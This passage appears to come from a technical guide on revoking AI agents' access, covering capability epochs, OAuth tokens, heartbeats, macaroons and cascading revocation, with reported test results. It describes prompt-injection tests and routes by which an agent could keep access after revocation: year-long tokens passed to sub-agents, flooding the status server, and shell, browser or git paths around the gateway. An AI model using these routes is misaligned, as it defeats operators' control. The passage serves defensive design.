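One change disables both publishing handles. The engineer can still publish because each grant here has its own count, whereas in KeyKOS the count belonged to the object. If the operator later renews the agent's grant, new handles will carry epoch 8 and `h31` will stay disabled.

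A password in the service's reply would still work after revocation, so the gateway should remove it from the reply, as CapSeal's broker does. A revocation can also arrive after an action is checked but before it takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) addresses this race by authorizing each action at the moment it commits.

### Removing a revoked tool from the model's view

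The code uses the same `live` test for listing tools and for running them, but a model may still have an old list. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), lets a server vary its list with the authorization on each request, so it can leave out a revoked tool. The server also sets how long clients may keep the list, and the protocol's official Python library reuses a stored list until that time runs out. With a five-minute lifetime, the release agent could still see the publishing tool for almost five minutes after losing it. Clients receive notices of changes only if they subscribe. The gateway must therefore refuse revoked handles whatever the model's list contains.

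Removing the tool is still worthwhile because models sometimes call tools they don't need. Kearns reports that an agent in one of GitHub's automated workflows called a repository search tool 342 times in a single run, 58% of all calls, although the workflow only had to scan local files.

### What PORTICO's tests showed

Santos-Grueiro published the PORTICO results in June 2026. Most came from tests with Qwen3-Coder 30B. The tests included the system described earlier, which received the same grants but never revoked them, and a version that used PORTICO's grants, checks and revocation but still showed the model every possible action.

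| Test | PORTICO | Same grants, no revocation | Full interface visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late attempts to reread a file that succeeded | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not reported |
| Forbidden writes through an old handle, scripted | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Not reported |
| Forbidden effects after planted text told the model to reuse a handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Blocked proposals in 20 runs after access had closed | 67 | 60 | 84 |
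| Blocked proposals in a separate set of eight tasks | 48 | Not reported | 39 |

The system with revocation refused every attempt, while the one without it allowed them all. This is unsurprising, since without revocation the handles remained valid. The tests of old handles show that the mechanism also works for file writes, changes to Git data and network requests.

The case for hiding tools is weaker. The monitor blocked 67 of the model's attempted actions under PORTICO and 84 when the full interface was visible, but neither version let a forbidden action through. In the separate set of tasks, the monitor blocked more actions under PORTICO. Checking every call provided the security in both sets, and the tests don't settle whether a shorter list of tools reduces the number of forbidden attempts.

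Revocation didn't reduce success in the rereading test, but it did on other tasks. In 185 runs of coding tasks that often needed extra files, PORTICO completed 161, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permissions. With only its starting access, the agent succeeded about 21% of the time, so most of PORTICO's success there depended on granting more access. On 14 tasks in real code repositories, every system finished every task with no forbidden effects. But across 42 further combinations of task and model, PORTICO succeeded in 31, and a version without revocation succeeded in all 42.

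Santos-Grueiro attributes that gap to contracts that closed access too early or offered no way to renew it, and to models that didn't ask for a new grant. The release agent could have this problem if its access closed as soon as version 4.3 went live and that version turned out to be faulty. The operator could keep the grant open until a health check passes, or let a failed health check trigger a new grant for restoring the old version.

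PORTICO's guarantees depend on three assumptions, and Zhu and Wang draw attention to the first two:

- **Complete mediation.** Every action has to pass through the monitor.
- **A sound tool catalogue.** The catalogue must correctly record what each call can affect. If it lists `restart_server` as harmless, but restarting loads the newest build, the agent can publish by restarting.
- **A well-written task contract.** When Santos-Grueiro deliberately added a rule granting access to the wrong file, the monitor enforced the mistake.

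The samples are also small. The blocked-proposal comparison after closure covers only four tasks, with five repeats of each, and Santos-Grueiro treats the repeats as checks on reproducibility rather than independent evidence. In the main runs, the same contract both controlled the agent and defined a violation, so a score of zero shows only that PORTICO enforced the contract, which could itself be wrong. The tests of old handles avoided this problem by using separate answer files that the monitor never read.

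### AgentCap's signed tokens

*AGENTCAP*, published in November 2026, puts the terms of a grant in a signed token. The token names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment. A policy engine issues the token, and a separate gateway checks it before passing the call to the tool.

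The signature proves that the policy engine issued those terms and that nobody has altered them. A revoked token still has a valid signature, so AgentCap's gateway also looks up whether someone has revoked the token and how many calls remain. An operator with one gateway gains little from the signature, since PORTICO's table already holds the terms. Signed tokens are more useful when one system grants access and another enforces it.

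AgentCap can also revoke access automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 by default, and each refused request or suspicious result multiplies the score by 0.7. Three in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses write access after the second and all access after the third. Each normal result closes only 1% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. In the banking example, which requires a score of 0.8 for payments, a new agent that made one refused request would need 79 normal results before it could make payments. An attacker could exploit this by planting text that provokes refused requests, so the operator needs a way to restore access after a false alarm.

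The published tests used two collections of planted-instruction attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. With GPT-5.4, the attacks succeeded 33.2% of the time on AgentDojo and 12.0% on InjecAgent without AgentCap, and never with it. With the older GPT-4o, AgentCap reduced the success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% on AgentDojo and from 23.2% to 8.6% on InjecAgent. Some of the attacks that still succeeded only required the model to write something, which a tool gateway can't prevent. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy didn't protect. When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points.

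These figures measure how well AgentCap stops misuse while an agent legitimately has access. PORTICO's tests of old handles measure what happens after access ends, so they are better evidence about revocation.

### When a shell or browser reaches the same resource

AgentCap also assumes that an attacker can't bypass its tool interface. That is hard to guarantee for an agent with a shell, which can run almost any program. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, points out that the agent's file tools and shell are two paths to the same files, so a rule that covers one doesn't automatically cover the other.

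PORTICO tries to work out which files and network addresses a shell command will touch, and it refuses unfamiliar commands or requests approval. But a command such as `python tidy.py` doesn't reveal what the script does. Santos-Grueiro checked this method only on the shell commands that appeared in the tests.

The release agent might have several routes that raising the epoch doesn't close:

| Route | Why it survives | What closes it |
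|---|---|---|
| A script calls the release service with a key from a settings file | The request never reaches the gateway | Cancel the key and remove it from the agent's machine |
| A browser is logged in to the release dashboard | The service accepts the browser's own login | End that login at the service |
| The shell runs `git push` to a branch that deploys automatically | Git has its own credential | Cancel the credential or block pushes to that branch |

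The last route can exist even in a careful design. The setup process for Anthropic's hosted agents builds the Git credential into the repository's connection settings. The agents can then push code without handling the credential, but revoking a tool handle wouldn't stop them from pushing.

Operating-system limits cover more routes than rules about tools do. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox restricts every program the shell starts and sends network traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. The built-in proxy filters by hostname, so it can't block the release dashboard while allowing a manual at the same hostname. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts individual browser requests and could apply a finer rule.

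The operator can also configure the release service to accept publishing requests only from the gateway and other approved systems. Requests made with a stolen key or by a script in the agent's shell would then fail even if the sandbox didn't block them. This rule wouldn't stop the agent from publishing through `git push`, because an approved deployment system contacts the release service in that case. The operator also has to revoke the agent's access to the branch that system publishes from.

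## Revoking tokens that travel over a network

A gateway can refuse a revoked tool call because every call passes through it. But if another company runs the release service and the agent contacts it directly over the internet, the agent proves its access with a bearer token. This is a string or signed record that gives access to whoever presents it. The operator can't delete the token from every place the agent may have copied it to, so revocation has to change how the release service responds to it.

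### Why a token that works offline is hard to recall

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) compares two styles of access token in OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs access to web services. A self-contained token includes its own terms and the issuer's signature, so the release service can check it without contacting another machine. A handle refers to a record on the authorization server, which issues tokens, and the release service must query that server to find out what the handle allows. Deleting the record revokes the handle but has no effect on a self-contained token.

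Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, call revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" when the receiver checks everything offline. The signature on the agent's token remains valid after the operator decides to revoke it, so the release service can start rejecting the token only by consulting its clock or new information from outside.

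### Short lifetimes and renewal

Subramanian and Sengupta suggest tokens that last about five minutes, which agents must renew at the authorization server. The operator revokes access by stopping renewals at that server, and the agent's last token expires whether or not the agent cooperates.

The longest time the agent can keep publishing after the operator revokes its access is:

```
D + min(L, C) + E
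```

- **D** is the delay before the revocation reaches the authorization server. The agent may renew its token just before then.
- **L** is the lifetime of a token.
- **C** is how long the release service reuses an earlier answer about a token's status. If the service never checks status, only L counts.
- **E** is the clock error, the most by which the release service's clock may run behind the authorization server's. A slow clock makes the service accept a token after it has expired.

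Suppose the delay is 10 seconds, the clock may be 5 seconds slow, and the service never checks status. With five-minute tokens, the agent can publish for up to 10 + 300 + 5 = 315 seconds. If the service also checks status and keeps each answer for 30 seconds, the limit falls to 10 + 30 + 5 = 45 seconds. The formula covers the time until the service accepts the agent's last request, so work it has already accepted may finish later.

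Shorter token lifetimes put more load on the authorization server. If 10,000 agents renew every 5 minutes, the server receives an average of about 33 requests a second, which rises to about 333 if they renew every 30 seconds. The load will exceed the average after an outage of several minutes, because most of the agents will try to renew as soon as the server returns. Each agent should therefore wait a random time before trying.

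A network failure can have opposite effects, depending on where it happens. If the agent can't reach the authorization server, it loses access within about five minutes even though nobody has revoked anything. If the operator can't reach the server, the server keeps renewing the agent's tokens and D has no limit. A dead man's switch on the server would cover the second case.

### How a chain of agents extends the delay

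Suppose the release agent gives a five-minute token to a test agent, which gives one to a deployment agent, which gives one to a monitoring agent. Each of these three renews its token from the agent above it. The operator revokes the release agent's access just after it has renewed.

| Agent | Last renewal | Token expires |
|---|---|---|
| Release agent | At the start | After 5 minutes |
| Test agent | Just before 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
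| Deployment agent | Just before 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
| Monitoring agent | Just before 15 minutes | After 20 minutes |

With the same delay as before and a clock error at each level, the monitoring agent keeps its access for up to 10 + 4 × (300 + 5) = 1,230 seconds, or 20.5 minutes.

Even that figure holds only if every agent follows the five-minute rule. A release agent that resists losing access could give the test agent a token that lasts a year in the five minutes before its own token expires. The release service should therefore check every token in the chain and refuse the request if any has expired. All four agents then lose access when the release agent's token expires, after at most 315 seconds.

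### Status checks, lists and accumulators

With an online status check, called introspection in OAuth, the release service queries the authorization server about a token before acting on it. If the service never reuses a response, the agent's access ends almost as soon as the server records the revocation. But the server must then handle a check for every request, so 10,000 agents each making one request a second produce 10,000 checks a second.

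For a chain of tokens, Subramanian and Sengupta suggest following each token's reference to its parent and checking every token. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, four levels add 200 milliseconds. They consider the extra latency of online checks acceptable in most cases, since network access is so common. A server that holds all the records can check a chain much faster. Bucci and colleagues mention a system that needed one table lookup for each delegation in the chain and one for the request. They recommend giving every delegation an expiry time, so that the server can discard its record of a revoked delegation once that delegation has expired.

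A service can check many tokens by downloading one published list instead of asking about each token separately. In *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), the issuer gives every new token a position in a list of bits. To revoke a token, the issuer changes the bit at that position, then signs and publishes the list. The release service downloads the list and looks up the position written in the token. At one bit per token, a list for a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. If ten services each fetch the list every 30 seconds, together they make one request every three seconds on average, however many agents there are.

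The issuer can authorize someone else to sign the list. An operator could therefore keep the revoke handle separate by letting a security team revoke tokens but not issue them. In November 2026 the design was close to becoming an internet standard and was with the RFC Editor, who prepares such standards for publication. The IETF, which develops these standards, counts at least six implementations and notes that the EU's digital identity wallet project is waiting for this one.

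A cryptographic accumulator condenses the set of valid tokens into one short value. Each token comes with a witness, which is data proving that the token belongs to the set. The issuer revokes a token by removing it from the set and publishing a new value, which the token's witness no longer matches. Other agents may then need new witnesses, and Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, objects that agents need network contact to get them. Looker and colleagues report that in 2026 accumulators still had scalability problems and no standard. Their main advantage is privacy, which matters little for a release agent, so a list is the better choice here.

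### Heartbeats

Deochake's own proposal gives an agent a long-lived credential that works only with a recent heartbeat, a small signed message from a parent, which may be another agent or a program the operator runs. By default, the parent signs a heartbeat every 10 seconds and includes the current interval's number. To publish, the agent signs a random challenge from the release service together with its latest heartbeat. The service checks the heartbeat's signature with a stored copy of the parent's public key, and the agent's signature with the public key in the agent's credential. It rejects a heartbeat more than three intervals old. The operator revokes access by making the parent stop signing, without having to send a message to the agent or the service.

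A revoked agent can keep its access for at most the maximum heartbeat age plus one interval plus the clock error, or 30 + 10 + E seconds. The extra interval is included because the service counts time in whole intervals. When Deochake set the service's clock 30 seconds slow, a revoked agent kept its access for 70 seconds. A fast clock shortens this time but can lock out agents that nobody has revoked.

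Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth in revocation time, but that figure comes from comparing 40 seconds with the lifetime of a one-hour token whose status no service checks. The improvement over five-minute tokens is 7.5-fold. An OAuth service that checks token status on every request can revoke access faster than heartbeats can, as long as the network is working.

In one test, five agents running GPT-4o-mini kept calling tools after Deochake killed the agent directing them. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Heartbeats limited the damage, but a release agent could still have put a bad version live with just one of those 48 calls.

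Another test used 49 agents in four levels. Killing the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, under the calculated limit of 20, and the lower levels took no longer than the upper ones. This result requires the service to check signatures for every level, but the paper's verification steps cover only one parent. A programmer who copied them unchanged would leave a low-level agent working for as long as its immediate parent kept signing.

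*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts Deochake's limit if the assumptions about timing and keys hold. A thief who copies the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and stopping that requires telling every service over the network to drop the key. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware. The release agent must never have the key for its own heartbeats, for the same reason that it must never have its own revoke handle.

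In Deochake's design, a parent cuts off one agent by no longer sending it heartbeats. But all the agents under a parent share the same heartbeat, so the excluded agent could copy one from a sibling. An operator who may need to cut off one agent without the others should give it a separate heartbeat key.

E, the language of Miller's forwarder, uses a similar idea. In the mailing-list thread *Comparing capability systems*, started by Karp (2026), Miller explains that a live reference between two machines breaks permanently when the connection's keep-alive messages stop for too long. The program then needs a separate, long-lived reference to get a new live one.

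The next table compares the methods, assuming a 10-second delay and a 5-second clock error. The services keep lists and accumulator values for 30 seconds. The heartbeats come from the operator's own machine, so stopping them takes no time.

| Method | Who can revoke | Longest use after revocation | What a network failure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens | Whoever controls renewal | 315 seconds | An agent that can't renew loses access |
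| Online check on every request | Whoever can change the server's record | About 10 seconds | The service has to refuse or guess |
| Published list | Whoever signs the list | 45 seconds | The service can use its copy until it expires |
| Accumulator | Whoever publishes the value | 45 seconds | As for a list, and valid agents may lack current witnesses |
| Heartbeats | Whoever controls the parent's signing key | 45 seconds | An agent that receives no heartbeats loses access |

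### How an outside party can revoke an OAuth token

OAuth's standard revocation request comes from the client, the program to which the server issued the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed it for events such as logging out or uninstalling an app. The authorization server refuses the request if the token doesn't belong to the client that sent it. The release agent can therefore use the request to give up its own access, but the operator can't use it to take that access away. If a tool gateway is the client, the operator can have it send the request, which is another reason to keep tokens in the gateway.

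The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens, the long-lived tokens that a client exchanges for new access tokens. It only recommends that they support revoking access tokens, so the agent may be able to keep publishing until its current access token expires. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the client has to assume that the token still works and try again later.

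Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposed a way for outside parties, such as a security tool or a company's login system, to have a user's tokens revoked. The outside party sends the user's identifier to the authorization server, which must revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues more. Revoking access tokens is again only recommended. The server's success reply means that revocation has begun. When revocation finishes, the server may send a separate notice using Shared Signals, a framework for passing security events between services.

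The request names a user rather than a token. If the release agent works under the operator's account, the request also logs out the operator and every other agent on that account. To avoid this, the agent needs its own account. Someone who stole the caller's credential could log out many users at once, so Parecki recommends a credential that permits only revocation and covers only the caller's own users.

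The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF. Parecki last revised it in February 2026, and it expired at the end of August. For now the operator has to use whatever revocation method the authorization server provides, such as an administrator's page, and should test it before starting the agent.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes another method, for agents whose keys are in secure hardware. The software that manages the keys subscribes to Shared Signals and destroys the keys when the company's login system revokes the agent's access. This works only if the signal reaches the agent's machine, so in this design the service also checks whether the credential has been revoked.

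### Macaroons and other tokens that holders can narrow

The release agent may want to give a helper less access than it has itself. As Karp notes, the holder of an opaque token (a random string) has to exchange it at a server for a narrower one. Holders of certificates and macaroons can narrow them offline.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, build their tokens from HMACs, short codes that only someone with the right key can compute. Suppose the release service issues a macaroon for publishing, and the operator adds two restrictions, called caveats:

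```
s0 = HMAC(service's secret key, "grant 812")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "version 4.3 only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "before 14:05")
```

The operator gives the agent the three pieces of text and `s2`, but not `s0` or `s1`. The agent can add a caveat by using `s2` as the key for the next code, but it can't remove one without an earlier code. The service recomputes the chain from its secret key, compares the final code and checks every caveat.

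A holder can make a macaroon expire sooner but not later, because all its caveats have to hold. Madden (2024) describes the same rule for OAuth tokens with macaroon caveats, where the earliest expiry time applies. A chain of helpers that narrow one macaroon therefore can't build up the 20-minute delay described above.

To be able to revoke a macaroon, the operator has to add a third-party caveat before giving it to the agent. Adding a caveat afterwards doesn't revoke anything, because the agent still has the version without it. The third-party caveat requires the agent to present fresh proof from another service that the grant still stands. If the operator runs that service and each proof lasts a minute, the operator can revoke the agent's access by refusing to issue more. Deochake points out that nobody can recall a proof the agent already has, so the agent may keep its access for up to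 a minute plus the clock error. The agent also loses access if the proof service fails.

Only the release service can verify its macaroons, because only it has the secret key. Birgisson and colleagues count this as a disadvantage, but it makes revoking a whole grant simple. The service can add grant 812 to its own table of revoked grants and refuse every macaroon that descends from it, without asking another company's server. If the service runs on several machines, it has to send the table to all of them. Madden gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

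### Refusing or allowing when the status is unknown

A service that can't check a token's status can either refuse the request (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). If it fails open, only the token's lifetime limits the exposure. For a service that caches status answers for 30 seconds, an outage raises the maximum exposure from 45 seconds to 3,615 seconds with one-hour tokens, but only to 315 seconds with five-minute tokens. An operator who chooses to fail open should therefore keep token lifetimes short.

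An agent that objects to revocation might cause the outage itself, for instance by flooding the status server with requests. It could then keep publishing if the system fails open, but if the system fails closed, anyone who can overload the server can stop every release.

Deochake argues for failing closed where a rogue agent could do irreversible harm, and heartbeats fail closed. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats at random, the service refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. Sending each heartbeat by two routes cut that to 0.01%. But real faults often last longer than one message, and after 40 seconds without heartbeats every agent stops. The operator can allow a grace period, but this extends a revoked agent's access by the same amount. Similarly, if a parent signs an hour's supply of heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection, an agent that already has them can use them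 for that hour even if it is revoked.

The release service can handle each operation differently. During an outage, it can still report the live version to the agent, since that information is of little use to a revoked agent. It should refuse new releases from the agent, because they can usually wait. The engineer on call may need to restore an old version during the outage, so the engineer's access shouldn't depend on the failed server. The operator could give the engineer a credential that the release service can check by itself, and accept that revoking it would take longer.

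## Deciding which delegated access ends with a revocation

Revoking the release agent's forwarder also cuts off any helper the agent shared it with, which is what the operator wants after the agent has acted on a planted instruction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the failure this prevents, in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it launched keep running without oversight.

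The same default is harmful when a helper is doing useful work. Suppose the release agent started a monitoring program that restores the previous version if errors rise. If the operator revokes the agent's access because a newer agent is taking over, the monitoring program stops too.

### The manager who leaves

Companies have the same problem when employees leave. *Question about a capability pattern* (Karp, 2022) describes a vice-president, Alice, who delegates access to a department manager, Bob, who delegates it to his staff. When Bob leaves, the company has to revoke his access. One of the people he delegated to might be a sock puppet, a false identity that Bob controls. The safe course is to revoke the whole chain, but that stops the department's work.

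One proposal gives the department's permissions to a proxy, a program that belongs to the job rather than to Bob. The proxy delegates to staff on the manager's instructions, and when Bob leaves, the company revokes only his access to the proxy. Karp objects that Bob could have told the proxy to delegate to a sock puppet while he was manager. Bakul Shah suggests attaching permissions to roles instead of people. Karp replies that Bob may have good reasons to delegate to himself, such as running a program with only some of his permissions. Someone still has to decide whether that program is a useful service or a back door.

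Rob Meijer would leave Bob's delegations in place and make Alice responsible for revoking the suspicious ones. Karp likes this, but John Kemp doubts it would work reliably because it depends on decisions by several people. Pierre Thierry's version depends less on such decisions. Everything Bob delegates starts inside his membrane and ends when the company revokes the membrane. If the legal department verifies a recipient, that recipient gets a separate membrane, and the next manager gets the revoke handles.

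In a later thread, *Access control use cases*, Karp (2025) debates the question with Jonathan Shapiro, one of the designers of EROS. Shapiro argues that when a company fires someone, it usually wants to end all of that person's access, whatever its source, but not the access that person delegated to others. Karp answers that only revoking the whole chain deals with sock puppets. Revoking by person works if the company knows which accounts belong to whom, but it is a weak method for agents, which can start sub-agents under new names in seconds.

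Thierry's approach suits the release agent best, because if nobody gets round to checking a helper, the helper loses access instead of keeping it. Instead of sharing its own forwarder, the agent asks the operator's program to create a separate one for each helper:

```js
function makeHelperAccess(agentForwarder, releaseService) {
  let target = agentForwarder;
  const forwarder = Object.freeze({
    publish(version) {
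      if (target === null) throw new Error("revoked");
      return target.publish(version);
    }
  });
  const control = Object.freeze({
    adopt()  { if (target !== null) target = releaseService; },
    revoke() { target = null; }
  });
  return [forwarder, control];
}
```

The helper gets `forwarder` and the operator keeps `control`. At first the helper's messages go through the agent's forwarder, so the helper loses access when the agent does. Once the operator has checked the helper and called `adopt`, the helper's messages go straight to the service, and it can keep its access after the agent's is revoked.

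### Three rules applied to one graph

Suppose the release agent has two sub-agents and also uses a shared worker, which a second operator has separately allowed to publish. Each arrow below is a grant of the same permission:

```
operator         -> release agent
release agent    -> test agent
release agent    -> deployment agent
release agent    -> shared worker
second operator  -> shared worker
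shared worker    -> uploader
```

The operator now withdraws the grant to the release agent. Who else loses access depends on the rule:

| Agent | Full cascade | Revoke only that grant | Keep anyone with an independent valid grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release agent | Loses access | Loses access | Loses access |
| Test agent | Loses access | Keeps access | Loses access |
| Deployment agent | Loses access | Keeps access | Loses access |
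| Shared worker | Loses access | Keeps access | Keeps access |
| Uploader | Loses access | Keeps access | Keeps access |

A full cascade interrupts the second operator's work, which violates the requirement that withdrawal leave other people's access intact. Revoking only the one grant lets the release agent get around the withdrawal by asking the deployment agent to publish. The last rule avoids both problems.

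A grant is independent only if it traces back to an operator without passing through the revoked grant. Checking that an agent still holds some grant isn't enough, because if the test agent and the deployment agent had granted access to each other, each would still hold a grant after the revocation, and both would keep their access. The surviving grant must also cover the same permission. If the second operator had allowed the worker to publish only the mobile app, the worker should lose its access to the website.

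Forwarders give nearly the same result without a graph. The worker holds one forwarder from each side, and revoking one doesn't affect the other, just as deleting one branch of a kernel's derivation tree doesn't affect the others. The uploader's access depends on which forwarder the worker passed on. If it was the release agent's, revoking that forwarder cuts off the uploader until the worker sends it the other one.

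### Why a list of current access is not enough

A system that stores only who has access today can't apply the last rule. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two histories in which the same agents have the same access. In one, a worker's access depends entirely on its manager's grant. In the other, the worker also has a grant directly from the organization. The same revocation should cut off the worker only in the first history, so the system has to record enough about who granted what to tell the two histories apart.

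Choi and colleagues also calculate how much extra storage revocation requires. For 100 agents and one permission, a system without revocation needs 100 bits, one for each agent. With revocation, it may need about 10,000 bits, because each agent could have a grant from the operator or from any of the other 99 agents. If each agent may have only one grantor, 700 bits are enough, but then no agent can have a second grant to fall back on. Since 10,000 bits is only 1.25 kilobytes, saving memory is a poor reason to forbid second grants.

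Keeping the record in a language model's notes is riskier. In 32 pairs of cases with opposite correct answers, GPT-5.6 got both answers right in 30 pairs when it had the full history, but in none when it had short summaries, which were identical within each pair. Choi and colleagues also had two smaller models keep their own notes as events arrived. Qwen3.6 answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly from its notes and 94 from an exact record of the grants. Gemma 4 answered 61 and 88. The tool gateway should therefore keep the record and decide which access ends.

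### VERA

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn the independent-grant rule into a programming interface for agent frameworks. A revocation names one grant, called an edge, rather than an agent or a token. If *G* is the graph of grants and *e* is the revoked edge, the agents that lose access are:

```
reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

Here `reach` means the set of agents that a chain of valid grants connects to a trusted starting point, such as an operator. To find the agents that a revocation cuts off, a program traces the graph of grants with and without the revoked grant and takes the difference.

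When several grants are revoked at once, the program has to remove all their edges before tracing, or update the graph after each removal. Suppose both operators withdraw their grants in the same minute. If the program checks each withdrawal against the original graph, the shared worker appears to keep its access both times because the other grant is still there. In a test on 39,991 sets of revoked edges in random graphs, checking each edge separately and combining the results missed at least one agent's loss of access in about 21% of the sets.

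VERA also lets another company check the result without contacting a central server. The operator's system sends a list of the agents that lose access and a signed chain of valid grants for each agent that keeps access. A dishonest sender could try to cut off the worker by leaving out its second grant. To prevent this, the organization running each agent signs a complete list of the grants that the agent has accepted, and the checker compares that list with what the sender provided. The checker rejected all 40 forged revocations of this kind.

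For the main evaluation, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They then replayed the resulting grants under different revocation rules. An agent had more than one grantor in 13 of the 25 combinations.

| Rule | Correct in 1,960 single revocations | Shared agents that rightly kept access, out of 320 |
|---|---|---|
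| VERA | 100% | 320 |
| Cascade to everything downstream | 35.7% | 0 |
| Cascade within one organization | 49.0% | Not reported |

VERA scored perfectly because its own rule was used as the definition of correct, so the other rows are more informative. The full cascade cut off every shared agent that should have kept access. The cascade within one organization missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss of access should have crossed into another organization. Liu and colleagues chose the workflows, and the 20 repeats add no new graphs, so these rates don't show how often companies would meet the problem. Speed should not be an obstacle, since a service does the work once per revocation, not on every tool call. For 2,000 agents, finding which ones lose access took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed proof took under half a second.

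The rule assumes one valid grant is enough. If publishing needs approval from two operators, the worker should lose access when either withdraws, which requires a different formula. VERA also relies on other software to deliver the revocation. After an agent encounters a planted instruction, the operator may prefer a full cascade, because the agent could have persuaded somebody to give its helper a second grant. The operator can restore the shared worker after checking it.

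### The proposed cascade for OAuth

OAuth's standard revocation request covers one token at a time. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, April 2026) proposes a request that names an agent and includes a number called `cascade_depth`. A value of 0 revokes only that agent, and −1 revokes everything below it. The request can also suspend access for a set number of seconds, which would suit the holiday freeze. The server replies with a list of the agents affected and any failures.

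Depth is a poor guide to who should lose access. On the example graph, a depth of 1 would cut off the shared worker even though it has an independent grant. If the worker had delegated access to an uploader with no other source of access, the uploader would keep its token. The draft has no rule for agents with two grantors, and its security section is still blank. By default, the server revokes all of an agent's tokens, which for the worker would include the token it got through the second operator.

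The draft was due to expire on 29 October 2026. A search in early December found no newer version, although a recent renewal might not have shown up yet. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an August draft with the same lead author, still lists revoking many tokens at once as a gap in OAuth. It also calls for users to be able to cancel one task and end all its access without affecting the agent's other tasks. In July, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposed real-time cascading revocation built from existing mechanisms.

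### Whether to forbid the agent from delegating

An operator could avoid cascades by forbidding the release agent from passing on its access. Bucci and colleagues call such bans an anti-pattern because holders get around them by sharing their credentials or relaying requests for the other party. Either way, the log shows the wrong user. Karp gives an example from HP, where the employee handbook made it a firing offence to share a login password with anyone outside IT. Virtually all managers still shared theirs with their assistants because they couldn't get their work done otherwise.

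Shapiro doubts that this argument still holds. A physical login device can't be in two places at once, and a good audit of logins would probably reveal sharing. Shapiro expects Bob to relay requests instead, since software can automate relaying, which is also harder to detect. Karp replies that most people don't know how to set up a relay, but a software agent could set one up without difficulty.

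Of the two workarounds, only a shared password can outlast a revocation, because it keeps working until someone changes it. Revoking the release agent's access also cuts off everyone who relays through the agent. But the operator can't cut off just one of them, or let one keep access after removing the agent. So if the gateway holds the credentials, a ban takes away the operator's control over individual helpers but doesn't let access outlast the revocation.

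Limits on what a helper receives are easier to enforce than a ban on delegation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends narrowing access at each step and checking it again at every privileged action. The release service can enforce an expiry time or a restriction to version 4.3 no matter how many agents pass the access along. Bucci and colleagues would also let delegators state preferences, or warn users who break a policy and let them explain why. That may work for people, but Bucci and colleagues expect agents to ignore restrictions on delegation. A ban can be enforced only in very restrictive environments, such as one where the agent has no secrets and all its messages to other programs pass through the gateway.

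### Copied, replaced and restored agents

An operator can also copy an agent, replace it with a new version or restore it from a saved state. If each copy inherits the full grant, total access grows with every copy. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units. Two copies with the same grant can spend 200 in total, though each stays within its limit.

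The paper solves this by keeping the grant in a ledger that the agents can't change. Suppose the release agent may publish five times a week and has done so twice. When the operator splits the agent into two copies, the ledger divides the remaining three publications between them and ends the original's access in the same step. Replacement works the same way, with one successor. If the ledger activated the successor first and retired the original later, a crash in between could leave both able to publish.

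When the operator revokes an agent's access, the ledger also refuses requests from all its descendants. A copy that was offline is refused the next time it tries to act. A descendant can continue only under a new grant from a source independent of the revoked chain. Unlike VERA, this design allows each agent only one parent, so a shared worker can't keep working under a second grant. The prototype gave the expected answer in 64 replays of 32 test decisions, but it doesn't check callers' identities, and a real system would have to.

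Restoring an agent from a saved state can bring back access it has lost. The saved state may contain a token that the agent has since used up or the operator has revoked, and no record of either event. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with single-use approvals. A service that checked only the signature accepted the old approval in both attempts, while a service that kept its own record of used approvals refused every attempt.

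The tool gateway described earlier keeps such a record. If the operator restores the release agent to yesterday's state, the agent gets back the text of handle `h31`, but the handle still carries epoch 7 and the grant is now at epoch 8. In *Matoi* (2026), the epoch also rises when someone reactivates a grant, and restarting a program never creates a new one.

Restoring the gateway itself is more dangerous, because a backup made before the revocation returns the grant to epoch 7 and `h31` works again. Zheng and colleagues cite a similar bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database. The operator should keep the revocation log outside the gateway's backup and reapply it before the gateway accepts any requests. If that log is lost too, the operator should cancel every old handle and issue new ones with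 epochs higher than any the gateway could have reached.

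## Stopping work under way and confirming that it has stopped

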